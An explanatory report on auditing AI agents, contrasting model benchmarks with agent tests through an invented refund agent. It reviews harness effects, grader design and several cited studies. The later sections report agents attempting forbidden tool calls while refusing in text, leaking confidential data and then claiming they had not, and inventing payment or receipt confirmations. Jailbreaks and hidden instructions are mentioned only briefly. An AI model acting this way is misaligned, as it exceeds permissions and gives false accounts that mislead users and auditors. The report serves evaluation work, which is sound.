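# Agent-specific testing evidence in third-party AI audits, and how it differs from model benchmarking

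## What an AI agent is, and what an outside audit of one examines

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out a series of actions, usually by operating other software, to reach a goal someone has given it. Companies use agents to answer customers, fix code, search records and move money. Before a company uses an agent it has bought, it may want a third-party audit, which is an outside check by someone other than the seller.

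People who audit agents draw on two older kinds of work. Auditors of ordinary business software review documents, settings and logs. AI researchers run tests, the most familiar being the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI models. But a benchmark score describes the model, which is only one part of an agent.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent, the refund agent. It can look up orders, read customers' emails, send email, issue refunds of up to $200, and escalate a case to a person. (The shop and the agent are invented.)

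At the centre is a model, the trained system that turns an input into an output. This one takes in text and produces text, and that is all it does. On its own it has no access to the shop's orders and no way to pay anyone. The harness, the software around the model, supplies the rest: the written instructions (prompts) that the model receives, the loop that keeps running it, the connections to tools, any memory that carries over, and limits such as the $200 cap. Model and harness together make the agent. One request goes through it like this:

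1. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back. The harness gives the model the email, the shop's instructions and a description of the available tools.
2. The model produces a tool call, a request that makes other software do something. This call asks the order system for the customer's recent orders. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's input: one kettle, $64, delivered six days ago.
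3. The harness runs the model again. The sender's address matches the one on the order, so the model makes a second tool call, for a $64 refund on that order.
4. The harness checks that $64 is under the cap and passes the call to the payment system, which sends the money.
5. The harness reports the payment back to the model, which makes a third call to email the customer a confirmation. The model's next output contains no tool call, and the loop stops.

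Had the kettle cost $260, the right move at step 3 would have been to escalate.

The full sequence of steps on one attempt is the trajectory, and the written record of it is the transcript, though many writers use the two words interchangeably. Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models, describe agent evaluations as tests of whether models can use tools in a "multi-turn feedback loop". The feedback matters because an early error can affect later steps. If the lookup at step 2 returns the wrong order, the model will probably refund that order at step 3 and confirm the refund at step 5.

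The model doesn't issue refunds itself. It writes a request, and other software decides whether to carry it out. A cap in the payment code will block a $260 refund whatever the model requests, but a cap written only in the prompt will block it only if the model follows that instruction. Testing the model alone can't show which kind of cap the shop has.

### Grading an answer and grading an action

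A benchmark writer could turn the kettle case into a question by stating that the shop refunds damaged goods within 30 days and that this kettle arrived broken six days ago, then asking whether the shop should refund it. The model answers yes, which matches the answer key, and gets the point.

An agent built on that same model can get the policy right and still refund the wrong order, pay twice, or confirm a refund it never made. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, compares how general-purpose models, chatbots and agents fail. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy. A system that can act may also process the wrong refund, claim to have done something it hasn't, or exceed its permissions.

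To look for failures like these, an assessor needs a test environment, which is a simulated or isolated setting with its own orders, customers and payment system, so that a mistaken refund costs nobody any money. The assessor also needs a grader, which decides whether an attempt passed. A grader can be a fixed rule, a program, another model or a person.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, gives a simple example of what a grader should check. A flight-booking agent may end by telling the user that the flight is booked, but the grader should check whether a reservation exists in the database. The paper also sketches a test for a refund agent much like the shop's. An outcome check looks at the final state (the refund processed and the support ticket resolved), and a trajectory check looks at the steps along the way (an identity check, a refund of no more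 than $100, and a confirmation). A model also judges whether the agent explained itself clearly and showed sympathy.

A model benchmark grades an answer, while an agent test grades actions and their effects in a particular configuration. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes this as a shift from asking whether an output is correct to asking whether the system behaved correctly over time, under uncertainty and within its constraints.

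El Filali and Bedar count the tool interfaces and the starting state of the environment as part of an agent test's input, along with the task itself. If the refund agent gets the same email twice, once with one kettle on the customer's account and once with two, it has taken two different tests. An agent that passes with one kettle on the account may well guess wrong when there are two.

| | Model benchmark | Agent test |
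|---|---|---|
| Object tested | The model | The model and its harness, with particular tools and settings |
| Input | A question or prompt | A task, the available tools, and the starting state of the test environment |
| What the grader looks at | The answer | The steps taken and the state they leave behind |
| Role of the harness | None beyond delivering the question and collecting the answer | Part of what the test measures |
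| Effect of permissions | None, since the answer sets nothing in motion | They settle which actions are possible and how much damage a wrong one can do |
| What makes a result go out of date | A new model version; test questions that have leaked into training data or become too easy to separate models | A change to the model, prompts, tools, permissions, data or use that could alter the agent's behaviour or its consequences |

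The word "harness" has two meanings, which can confuse people reading test reports. Anthropic distinguishes the agent harness, which is the sense used in the table, from the evaluation harness, the software that supplies test tasks, records the attempts and adds up the scores. The shop is buying a model and an agent harness, and the customer never interacts with the evaluation harness. In Anthropic's view, anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the agent harness and the model working together.

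Some tests can be described as both model benchmarks and agent tests. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives an AI system real bug reports from public software projects and runs each project's own tests on the repair. Singapore AISI lists it among the standard benchmarks for models, while Anthropic calls it a benchmark for coding agents. Both descriptions are fair, because the system under test takes many steps and uses tools, but people mostly quote the score to compare models. The label matters less to a buyer than whether the tester used the harness, tools and permissions the buyer will use, because a score obtained with different ones describes a different agent.

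### Who takes part, and what they produce

An audit usually involves a vendor, an assessor, a certifier and a buyer. The vendor builds and sells the agent, often using another company's model. The assessor, an outside party, tests or audits the agent. The certifier issues a certificate if the agent meets a published standard. The buyer, here the shop, puts the agent in front of customers and bears the cost of the refunds.

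One organisation can hold more than one of these roles. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American firm, develops AIUC-1, a private standard for agents, runs the recurring technical tests and issues the certificate. Accredited outside auditors assess the vendor's controls (its technical and organisational safeguards). A buyer who reads "independently certified" should therefore ask who did which part.

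AIUC has also defined terms for the results of this work in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its July 2026 response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. The FSB published its final report on 15 October. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the report sets out twelve voluntary practices, and the revisions after the consultation added material on agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. AIUC's definitions are one company's proposals, and AIUC discloses a commercial interest in third-party assurance. They are still useful, because vendors can easily confuse four things that a buyer needs to distinguish.

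A test report records how an assessor tested the agent and what happened. For the refund agent, the assessor might write that a given version received 200 made-up refund requests and handled 188 correctly, and explain how the grader decided which were correct. The assessor doesn't have to judge whether the shop should use the agent.

An audit opinion is the assessor's judgement of whether the controls meet stated criteria, based on evidence that may include test reports, procedures, system settings and activity logs. "Test report" and "audit opinion" have their ordinary meanings from testing and auditing. AIUC's definitions help with the other two terms.

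A certificate usually indicates, in AIUC's words, "conformity with specified criteria". This means that the agent (or the vendor, depending on the standard) met the certifier's requirements. The certificate is more useful to the shop if those requirements cover what the shop needs and the certified version closely resembles the one the shop will run.

Deployment-specific assurance is an assessment of one agent in the setting where it is used. A competent assessor, independent of the people who build and run the agent, examines whether the controls for that use and configuration are "suitably designed and, where applicable, operating effectively within an approved operating envelope". The operating envelope is the set of tasks, data, tools, limits and approvals within which the agent may work. For the refund agent, it would include the $200 cap, the order system, the email account, and the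 rule that larger claims go to a person.

"Suitably designed" and "operating effectively" require different evidence. The shop can show that the cap is suitably designed by producing the setting in the payment software. To show that the cap is operating effectively, the shop needs something like a log of a $260 request that the software refused. A control can be suitably designed but not operate effectively, for instance if a later update switched the check off.

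AIUC accepts this kind of assurance from an internal audit team if the team is skilled and independent enough. It says companies should consider an external assessor if the team lacks the skill, independence or access to evidence, or if the agent has substantial autonomy or affects critical operations or customers.

Suppose the vendor holds a certificate for the refund agent, and the shop then raises the cap to $1,000 and connects the agent to its loyalty-points system. The certificate may still be valid for the version the certifier examined, but it gives the shop little reason to trust the new cap or the new connection. AIUC would call this a material change, meaning one that could reasonably alter the risk, how a control works, or an earlier conclusion about the agent. It would have the buyer reassess whatever the change affects, and reconsider using the agent at all if the change takes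 it outside the approved limits.

AIUC argues on similar grounds that a provider's certificates and tests of the underlying model can inform a buyer's checks but can't show that a particular deployment is properly set up and controlled. The argument holds up, since questioning a model can't reveal whether the shop's payment software enforces a cap, although AIUC sells assurance and so has a reason to want buyers to look beyond the model. The argument also somewhat weakens the case for the certificates AIUC itself issues. Under AIUC's definitions, neither a certificate nor an assurance conclusion guarantees safety or shifts accountability for the deployment away from the buyer.

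### The evidence in a report

An assessor can use several kinds of evidence. Benchmark scores for the underlying model are often the easiest to get. Task tests put the whole agent through made-up jobs in a test environment. Repeating the same job shows how often the agent fails, since an agent that handles an email correctly today may handle the same email differently tomorrow. In adversarial tests, the assessor attacks the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a customer's message. The assessor can also check the tests themselves by reading transcripts to see whether the passes were legitimate and the failures were graded correctly. After launch, execution logs record what the agent did, with which permissions and whose approval, and other reports describe incidents and near misses. Documents cover the versions, prompts and tools in use, the policies, the supplier's duty to announce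 changes, the problems still open, and the dates on which any exceptions expire.

AIUC shows how some of these fit together with a hypothetical example in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The control objective is that the agent can use only approved tools, within set transaction limits. The vendor's settings and tool-call records are evidence that the control exists. An independent tester then tries to get the agent to break this control by attempting unauthorised actions and access to restricted data. The report gives the pass mark, what the tester found, what the vendor fixed, the result of the retest, and the risk that remains. AIUC leaves the buyer to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

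## Model benchmark scores: what they show about an agent and what they miss

An assessor can easily get a benchmark score for the model, because the model's developer has often published one already. In the simplest kind of benchmark, the score is the percentage of answers that match the answer key. MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, works this way.

El Filali and Bedar describe two ways of scoring by computer. In log-likelihood scoring, the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next piece of text and counts the most probable letter as its choice, so the model doesn't write an answer. This takes little computing and gives the same result on a rerun. In generative scoring, the model writes a response and a grader checks it. Testers need this for code and long answers, but it is harder to automate because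 two correct answers can look very different.

Even model benchmark scores depend a bit on the test setup. El Filali and Bedar warn that a model can do much worse if the prompt format differs from the one it was trained on, and that log-likelihood scoring may give a model a higher score because it suits the test's answer format.

### A first screen

A question-and-answer benchmark uses the same questions and answer key for every model, so a buyer can compare models from different developers. A vendor can also rerun the questions when its supplier releases a new version and see whether anything broke. Tests cost more when the model has to take actions. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine such tests for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, and the average cost of testing one agent ranged from $13 to over $450, depending on the test.

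There is a good case for keeping model scores in an audit report as a first screen. If the model behind the refund agent can't apply a returns policy to a return described in a paragraph, the assessor has little reason to build a fake payment system to test the agent. Singapore AISI also treats standard benchmarks as a possible starting point, though rarely a sufficient one.

Benchmark scores can be useful for screening agents even when they are somewhat wrong. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer, and found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed the ranking of the 19 agents (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). The original scores should therefore be good enough for drawing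 up a shortlist, but they are less reliable for estimating how often an agent will fail.

Benchmark scores stop being useful for screening models once they bunch together at the top. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of reasoning benchmarks, tests models on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 without an agent harness or tools. The model receives a puzzle and returns a grid. In ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 all score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, is two points behind. On ARC-AGI-3, where the model has to act, Inkling 2 Small scores 2.55%, compared with 97.72% for Fable 5.2.

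The third test differs from the first in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of acting rather than answering. But someone who saw only the ARC-AGI-1 scores would have thought the two models nearly equal.

### The same model in a different harness

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, so its performance depends heavily on what it remembers from earlier turns, which the harness largely controls.

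ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives results for one model in two harnesses. The standard harness is deliberately minimal and is the same for every company's models. It carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

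GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, at about $19,000. The gap was wider at the "low" reasoning setting, where it scored 17.5% and 98.0% respectively. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize figures from November 2026 in which the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with the adapted one.

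ARC Prize publishes both scores because the standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the help its developer built for it. A shop will run its refund agent in a different harness from either of these, and the 100% score will be of little use if that harness drops the result of an order lookup before the model decides on the refund.

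Harness choices can also reverse a ranking. OpenAI's July 2026 post *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes the effect of retaining reasoning and condensing conversations on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as 38.3%, which put the model ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, though OpenAI hadn't used the official test setup. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, told the outlet that using different settings for different companies may create a parity problem but is acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

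CORE-Bench is closer to ordinary work than a puzzle game is. The agent gets the code and data behind a published scientific paper and has to reproduce its results. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had tested many models on it with one harness, CORE-Agent. The team's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) compares those results with runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness.

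| Model | Score with CORE-Agent | Score with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

The older Opus 4.1 beats Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent but loses to it by 36 points with Claude Code. Each score comes from a single run, so the smaller gaps could partly be luck. The team isn't sure why the results differ. The newer models may be better tuned to Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Either way, a vendor that puts a newer model into an old harness can't assume the agent will improve.

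In 21,730 runs with nine models, Kapoor and colleagues found signs that the harness affects an agent's score. A specialised harness beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, the most demanding version of that test, and in 11 of 12 on a set of software repairs. On a web-browsing test, one setup cost $1,577 and another $171, with scores two points apart. The two setups also used different models, so these differences can't be attributed to the harness alone.

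A vendor's harness does not always give a model a higher score. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is roughly the length of task it can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that neither Claude Code nor OpenAI's Codex beat METR's own default harnesses when running Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Claude Code therefore nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score on one set of tasks but gave it no apparent advantage on another, so an assessor can't apply a standard correction for the vendor's harness to a published score.

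Small parts of a harness can also change an agent's behavior. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) changed one component at a time. In 3,000 trials, six models answered questions about the US midterm elections using the same search results. Adding a short memory that the user preferred a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. The refund agent might carry a memory such as "this customer complains often", and testing the bare model would not show how that memory affects refunds.

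The computer on which a test runs can also affect the score. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the same Claude model in the same harness attempted the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks under six limits on computing resources. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one.

Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount cut crashes from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate stayed within the noise because many of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, success rose faster than crashes fell because the test had become easier. The agent could now use approaches that needed more memory, such as installing large software packages.

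On SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, giving the agent five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads under 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has since used Anthropic's method to set its time, processor and memory limits. Scores also vary by chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, found that single-run scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

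A shop choosing between two refund agents can probably ignore a two-point lead on a leaderboard. A forty-point lead deserves attention, but the shop should still find out which harness produced it.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Buyers want to know whether an agent will decline to do the wrong thing, as well as whether it can do a task. Model developers often point to refusal rates, the share of harmful requests that a model turns down. Most safety benchmarks measure this from the model's text, but an agent can also act, and its actions may not match its text.

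In 2024, Kumar and colleagues tested a web-browsing agent built on GPT-4o. The agent pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours after people reworded the prompts, although the model refused the same requests in chat. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) looked for the same mismatch in six newer models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers gave each model mock tools in six regulated fields, such as finance and pharmaceuticals, and asked it to do things it wasn't supposed to do, such as pull patient records. Some requests included a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get a model to ignore its safety training, and others were plain. Each request ran under three sets of standing instructions: one neutral, one telling the model to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool, and one urging it to call tools first and use all of them. With repeats,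 variations and some harmless requests as a control, this produced 17,420 usable results. Fixed rules decided whether a tool call was forbidden, so no model had to judge the actions.

Even under the safety instructions, Cartagena and Teixeira found 219 runs in which the model attempted the forbidden call and then refused the request in its final message. These runs made up about 5% of the harmful requests run under those instructions, and all six models did this at least once. Under the instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in text 266 times, but it had attempted the forbidden call in 211 of those runs (79%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done so in 7% of its text refusals.

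The standing instructions had a large effect on the calls themselves. GPT-5.2 avoided every forbidden call in 73% of runs under the safety instructions, 31% under the neutral ones and 16% when encouraged to use tools. A shop might easily write instructions like the third set, since it wants the agent to look up the order before replying. The refusal rate a developer measures under its own instructions may therefore not apply to the shop's agent.

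There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. The tools handed over all their data without a login or any other check, whereas real systems would usually have one. The scoring also looked only at the final message, so some models may have fetched the data and then declined to pass it on. That is better than leaking it, but if the tool call had issued a refund, a later refusal would not reverse it.

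The comparison between models is also weaker than it appears, because an agent that makes no tool calls gets a perfect score on this measure, even if its job is to issue refunds. Under neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models, but it made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

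The models date from February 2026 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones. The measurement problem remains, because a tester who reads only the text can't tell a real refusal from one the model writes after making a forbidden tool call.

Cartagena and Teixeira also tried software that blocked forbidden calls. Under neutral instructions, it cut the share of runs in which personal data reached the model's answer by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. There was no detectable drop in how often the models attempted forbidden calls, although the experiment could have missed a drop of less than about 10 percentage points. This supports putting the refund agent's $200 cap in the payment code, and gives the assessor a reason to count attempted refunds as well as completed ones.

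### Why the supplier's system card isn't a test of the vendor's agent

In a system card, the developer of a new model reports its own tests of the model. A vendor that builds an agent on the model may give buyers the system card or the launch announcement as evidence that the agent is safe.

OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, contains the sort of figures a vendor might quote. One is the model's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3, which came from the Provider Adapter. Another comes from a test of whether models go beyond their intended scope when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-6 Astra never did, while GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards OpenAI uses in production, did so 48% of the time.

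The second result gives the shop some relevant evidence, but OpenAI chose the task, the tools and the limits. The refund agent has the vendor's prompt, a live payment tool and customers who get angry, and OpenAI tested none of these. The shop can't tell from the result whether the agent will try to refund $260 when a customer insists.

A model with high scores can also have problems that matter in customer service. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's judgement, based partly on other users' reactions, but a shop would want to check for this problem using its own customers' emails.

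The vendor can fairly reply that developers now publish agent tests too. For example, OpenAI's announcement lists Terminal-Bench 4.0. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* explains that each task contains an instruction, a working computer environment and a script that tests the result, and that testers report scores for a particular pairing of model and agent. The published score therefore comes from an agent test, but it was measured on a different agent from the vendor's.

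The vendor's refund agent shares only the model with the system that the supplier tested. The supplier's Terminal-Bench score would apply fairly well if the vendor instead sold a coding agent with the same harness and similar permissions.

An agent may not run the same model that was benchmarked. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind a web address without telling anyone, and that services reselling access to many models may serve differently compressed versions under one name. A vendor can therefore cite the right system card while its agent runs a slightly different model, so the assessor should record which provider and model version the agent used on the day of the test.

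## Task tests in simulated environments: scoring what the agent did

To find out how the refund agent handles refunds, an assessor has to give it some, in a test environment that copies the shop.

Many of these tests follow the design of τ-bench (tau-bench), a benchmark for customer-service agents from June 2024. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, calls it the de facto standard in its announcement *τ³-Bench*. Sierra builds agents itself, but other researchers also use τ-bench widely.

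### Building the test

Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle uses a chat window on the shop's website instead of email. An assessor could build a τ-bench-style test of this case as follows:

1. The assessor fills a database with made-up customers, orders and payments, including a $64 kettle delivered six days ago. Every attempt starts from the same data.
2. The assessor connects the agent to working copies of its tools. Some only read the database, such as the order lookup. Others change it, such as the refund tool, which records a payment without sending any money.
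3. The agent receives the shop's written policy. It must confirm the customer's identity before paying, refund damaged goods within 30 days, pass claims over $200 to a person, and email a receipt after each refund.
4. The assessor writes the task, which consists of a scenario for the customer and the result the agent should reach. The agent sees neither.
5. A second model plays the customer by following the scenario. It might open with "my kettle is broken" and give its order number only if the agent asks.
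6. When the conversation ends, the grader compares what happened with the expected result.

The original τ-bench has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that an agent passes if the final database is identical to the expected one and the agent's replies contain the information the customer needed. A program checks the replies by searching for particular strings of text.

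τ²-bench, from 2025, has a telecom section in which only the customer can take some of the steps, so the agent has to talk them through it. *PolicyGuide* (2026) sorts the tasks into those where the agent should make a change and those where it should refuse because the request breaks the policy. A refund test needs both kinds, since an agent that pays everyone would pass every task in which the customer deserves a refund.

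The latest version, τ³-Bench, adds voice conversations and tests in which the agent must find the rules in a large collection of company documents. In an undated ranking by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, Qwen3.8 Max scored highest on the banking test, at 51.3%. Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 scored within a point of it.

### What the grader checks

An outcome check suits tasks that an agent can complete correctly in several ways. The assessor has to decide which parts of the final state to compare, because an agent can make the right change and also make a wrong one. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026) presents 507 business tasks whose graders accept any valid route but reject wrong, missing or extra effects. Many failed attempts ended cleanly after the agent had made valid changes, so a clean ending was poor evidence that the agent had completed the task.

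Another option is to compare the agent's tool calls with a reference list. OECD's *Tool Call Accuracy* gives the formula for a common measure:

Tool call accuracy = correct tool calls made ÷ tool calls in the reference list

A call counts as correct only if it matches the reference in content and order. For the kettle, the reference calls might confirm the customer's identity, look up the order, issue the refund, and email the receipt. An agent that makes all four calls in that order scores 100%.

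An agent that looks up the order before confirming the customer's identity scores 75% because one of those calls is out of sequence, even though it still confirms the identity before paying the refund. An agent that never confirms the identity also scores 75%. An agent that makes all four calls and then pays the refund again can score 100%, because the formula divides by the number of calls in the reference list and doesn't penalize extra calls.

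Singapore AISI recommends exact-sequence measures for agents with a predefined workflow, where the agent is supposed to follow the steps in order. For more open-ended agents, it prefers milestones and checks on the resulting state. A milestone check might require the agent to confirm a customer's identity before issuing a refund, but let it look up the order at any point. ToolSandbox, an earlier benchmark, similarly scores intermediate states and specifies which ones must come before others.

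Some tests combine several checks. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) describes 555 customer-management tasks. Each task may specify the agent's actions, their details and order, its reply, the records it should change and the records it must leave alone, and the agent has to pass every check set for that task. Sixteen systems passed between 64% and 84% of the tasks.

Fixed rules are a poor way to judge whether an agent explained a refusal clearly, so assessors often use a model to grade this. Singapore AISI warns that a model grader can be inconsistent between runs and may share the biases of the system it is grading. Even a consistent grader can be wrong. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 attempts at τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks and graded them in several ways. The model grader gave the same verdict when repeated 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's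 outcome check only 56.2%.

In 11 attempts, the agent made a database change that the policy forbade. The model grader passed at least 10 of them, even when given the policy, and a stronger model passed 6. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether a change should have happened with whether one did. An assessor should therefore use a rule to check whether the refund agent paid someone it shouldn't have, and save the model grader for questions such as tone.

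### One refund, conflicting verdicts

Suppose the refund agent looks up the kettle order and pays back $64 but skips the identity check. It then tells the customer, "I've emailed your receipt," even though it never called the email tool.

| Check | What the grader looks at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome check on payments | One refund of $64, on the right order | Pass |
| Trajectory check | Whether the agent confirmed the customer's identity before paying | Fail |
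| Claims against actions | The sentence about the receipt, compared with the tool calls | Fail |
| Tool call accuracy | Two of the four reference calls | 50% |

The assessor could extend the outcome check to the outbox, which would reveal the missing receipt but not the skipped identity check, because the payment records look the same with or without one. The refund went to the right person in this test because the customer was genuine, but in production the same agent might pay anyone who has found an order number.

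The 50% score doesn't help much either. An agent that confirmed the customer's identity, looked up the order and then stopped would also score 50%, although it would have failed differently, by leaving the customer without a refund.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls results like the kettle refund "corrupt success", meaning the agent finished the task by breaking rules that a production system would have to enforce. Its examples from τ-bench-style grading include bypassed authorisation and made-up confirmations.

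Some broken rules matter less. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs that had perfect scores on τ²-bench and found many violations. In 128 of 140 runs with a Claude model, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade. A shop probably wouldn't mind that. In 11 other instances, the agent did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator, which is more worrying when the sum is a refund. Before the test, the shop and the assessor need to agree which violations should fail an attempt and which should only be noted.

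### Finishing the job and handling data safely

The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes tested whether agents leak private information during ordinary work, when nobody is attacking them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports the results.

Each institute designed six tasks, and in every one the agent came across information that it shouldn't share with some of the people involved. Singapore's tasks were two rounds of employee onboarding, scheduling a meeting with an outside company, answering a question about a late delivery, handling a refund, and providing technical support. Korea's were sorting security flaws, moving software settings into a public repository, passing VIP customers' requests to outside partners, booking a flight, compiling a progress report, and writing public help pages.

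Each institute ran all 12 tasks in its own test environment. Both used the same three unnamed models, two closed and one with public weights, and ran each task ten times per model, for 720 runs between them. A fourth model played the user and graded the transcripts, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, against 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria per task.

Some criteria covered correctness, such as whether the agent scheduled the meeting for the right time. Others covered safety, such as whether it kept internal notes out of emails to the other company. The institutes tried to make the criteria factual, so a grader would check emails for API keys (passwords that software uses) rather than for "sensitive information".

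Seventeen runs hit a length limit and didn't count. Across the remaining runs, agents met every correctness criterion in 55% and every safety criterion in 58% of those where safety could be graded, according to totals calculated from the institutes' tables. They met all the correctness and safety criteria in only 27%. The table shows this combined result for each model.

| Model | Singapore's tasks, run in Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run in Korea | Korea's tasks, run in Singapore | Korea's tasks, run in Korea |
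|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (closed) | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B (closed) | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C (open weights) | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

These percentages are low partly because an agent fails the run if it misses a single criterion. Scored on each criterion separately, the agents met 74% to 94% of the correctness criteria and 80% to 100% of the safety criteria, depending on the model and the setup.

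The late-delivery task shows why Baek and colleagues want separate scores for finishing a task and handling data safely. A pushy customer asked for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent wasn't allowed to give. In every one of Singapore's runs, Models A and C met all the correctness criteria but broke at least one safety criterion. Model B met every safety criterion but did slightly worse on correctness. A buyer who saw only the correctness scores would have chosen A or C over B, despite their safety failures.

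An agent can also look safe because it never got far enough to do harm. For example, it can't leak anything in an email it never sends. The institutes marked a safety criterion "not applicable" in such cases and reported how often this happened. The share was 19% for Model C on Korea's tasks in Korea's environment.

The transcripts include a refund case much like the shop's. The company had flagged a customer as a critical risk, so a supervisor had to handle the refund and the agent had to keep the flag secret. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it must not share the flag. It then sent the customer a message listing the risk level, the watchlist status and the concerns about past refunds, and reported that it had revealed none of this.

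In a flight-booking run, the agent clicked "Pay" and claimed to see a message that the payment had gone through, though the tool had returned none. The agent then added two flights to a real Google calendar and told the user that the booking was complete.

People checked the model grader on a tenth of the runs and agreed with it on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's. It did much better than the model grader in Im's experiment, probably in part because the institutes gave it narrow factual questions.

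An earlier exercise had less success with model graders. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes 2025 work by a network of public bodies that test AI, with participants from eight countries and the European Commission. One part tested two models, acting as agents, for data leaks and fraud, using about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools across nine languages. The two model graders disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time, and were more lenient than people in most languages.

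The agents' best pass rates in any language were about 57% and 35%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise that used conversations. The models and topics also differed, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the tools. UK AISI treats these results as indicative and says the main purpose was to work out how to test agents. In the other part of the exercise, which covered cybersecurity, agents ran into bugs in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed.

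### Acting before the evidence supports it

An agent can pay the right refund without checking whether it was due. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeActBench, which tests for this. Suppose a customer says the shop charged them twice, and the agent has to refund the second charge, C2. The agent should establish that C2 is a duplicate, that it qualifies for a refund, and how much it was. If the agent looks up only the first charge, C1, and sees $49.99, it has learned nothing about C2, even if C2 also turns out to be $49.99.

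SafeActBench has 656 cases in six fields, including customer service, finance and healthcare. For each action, it lists the facts the agent must have before it acts. A program then checks the tool calls to see whether the agent had obtained each fact, about the right charge or person, before acting. In some cases the agent should investigate and then do nothing, and it fails if it refuses without investigating.

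Lin and colleagues tested five models, each in two harnesses. When the models only had to say whether a proposed action should go ahead, they were right 78% to 98% of the time. When they had to investigate and carry out a single action themselves, they succeeded 31% to 61% of the time. The two tests used different cases, but the gap remained when the researchers gave three of the agents the same cases in both forms. All three scored at least 95% when judging a proposed action and no more than 52% when carrying out the task.

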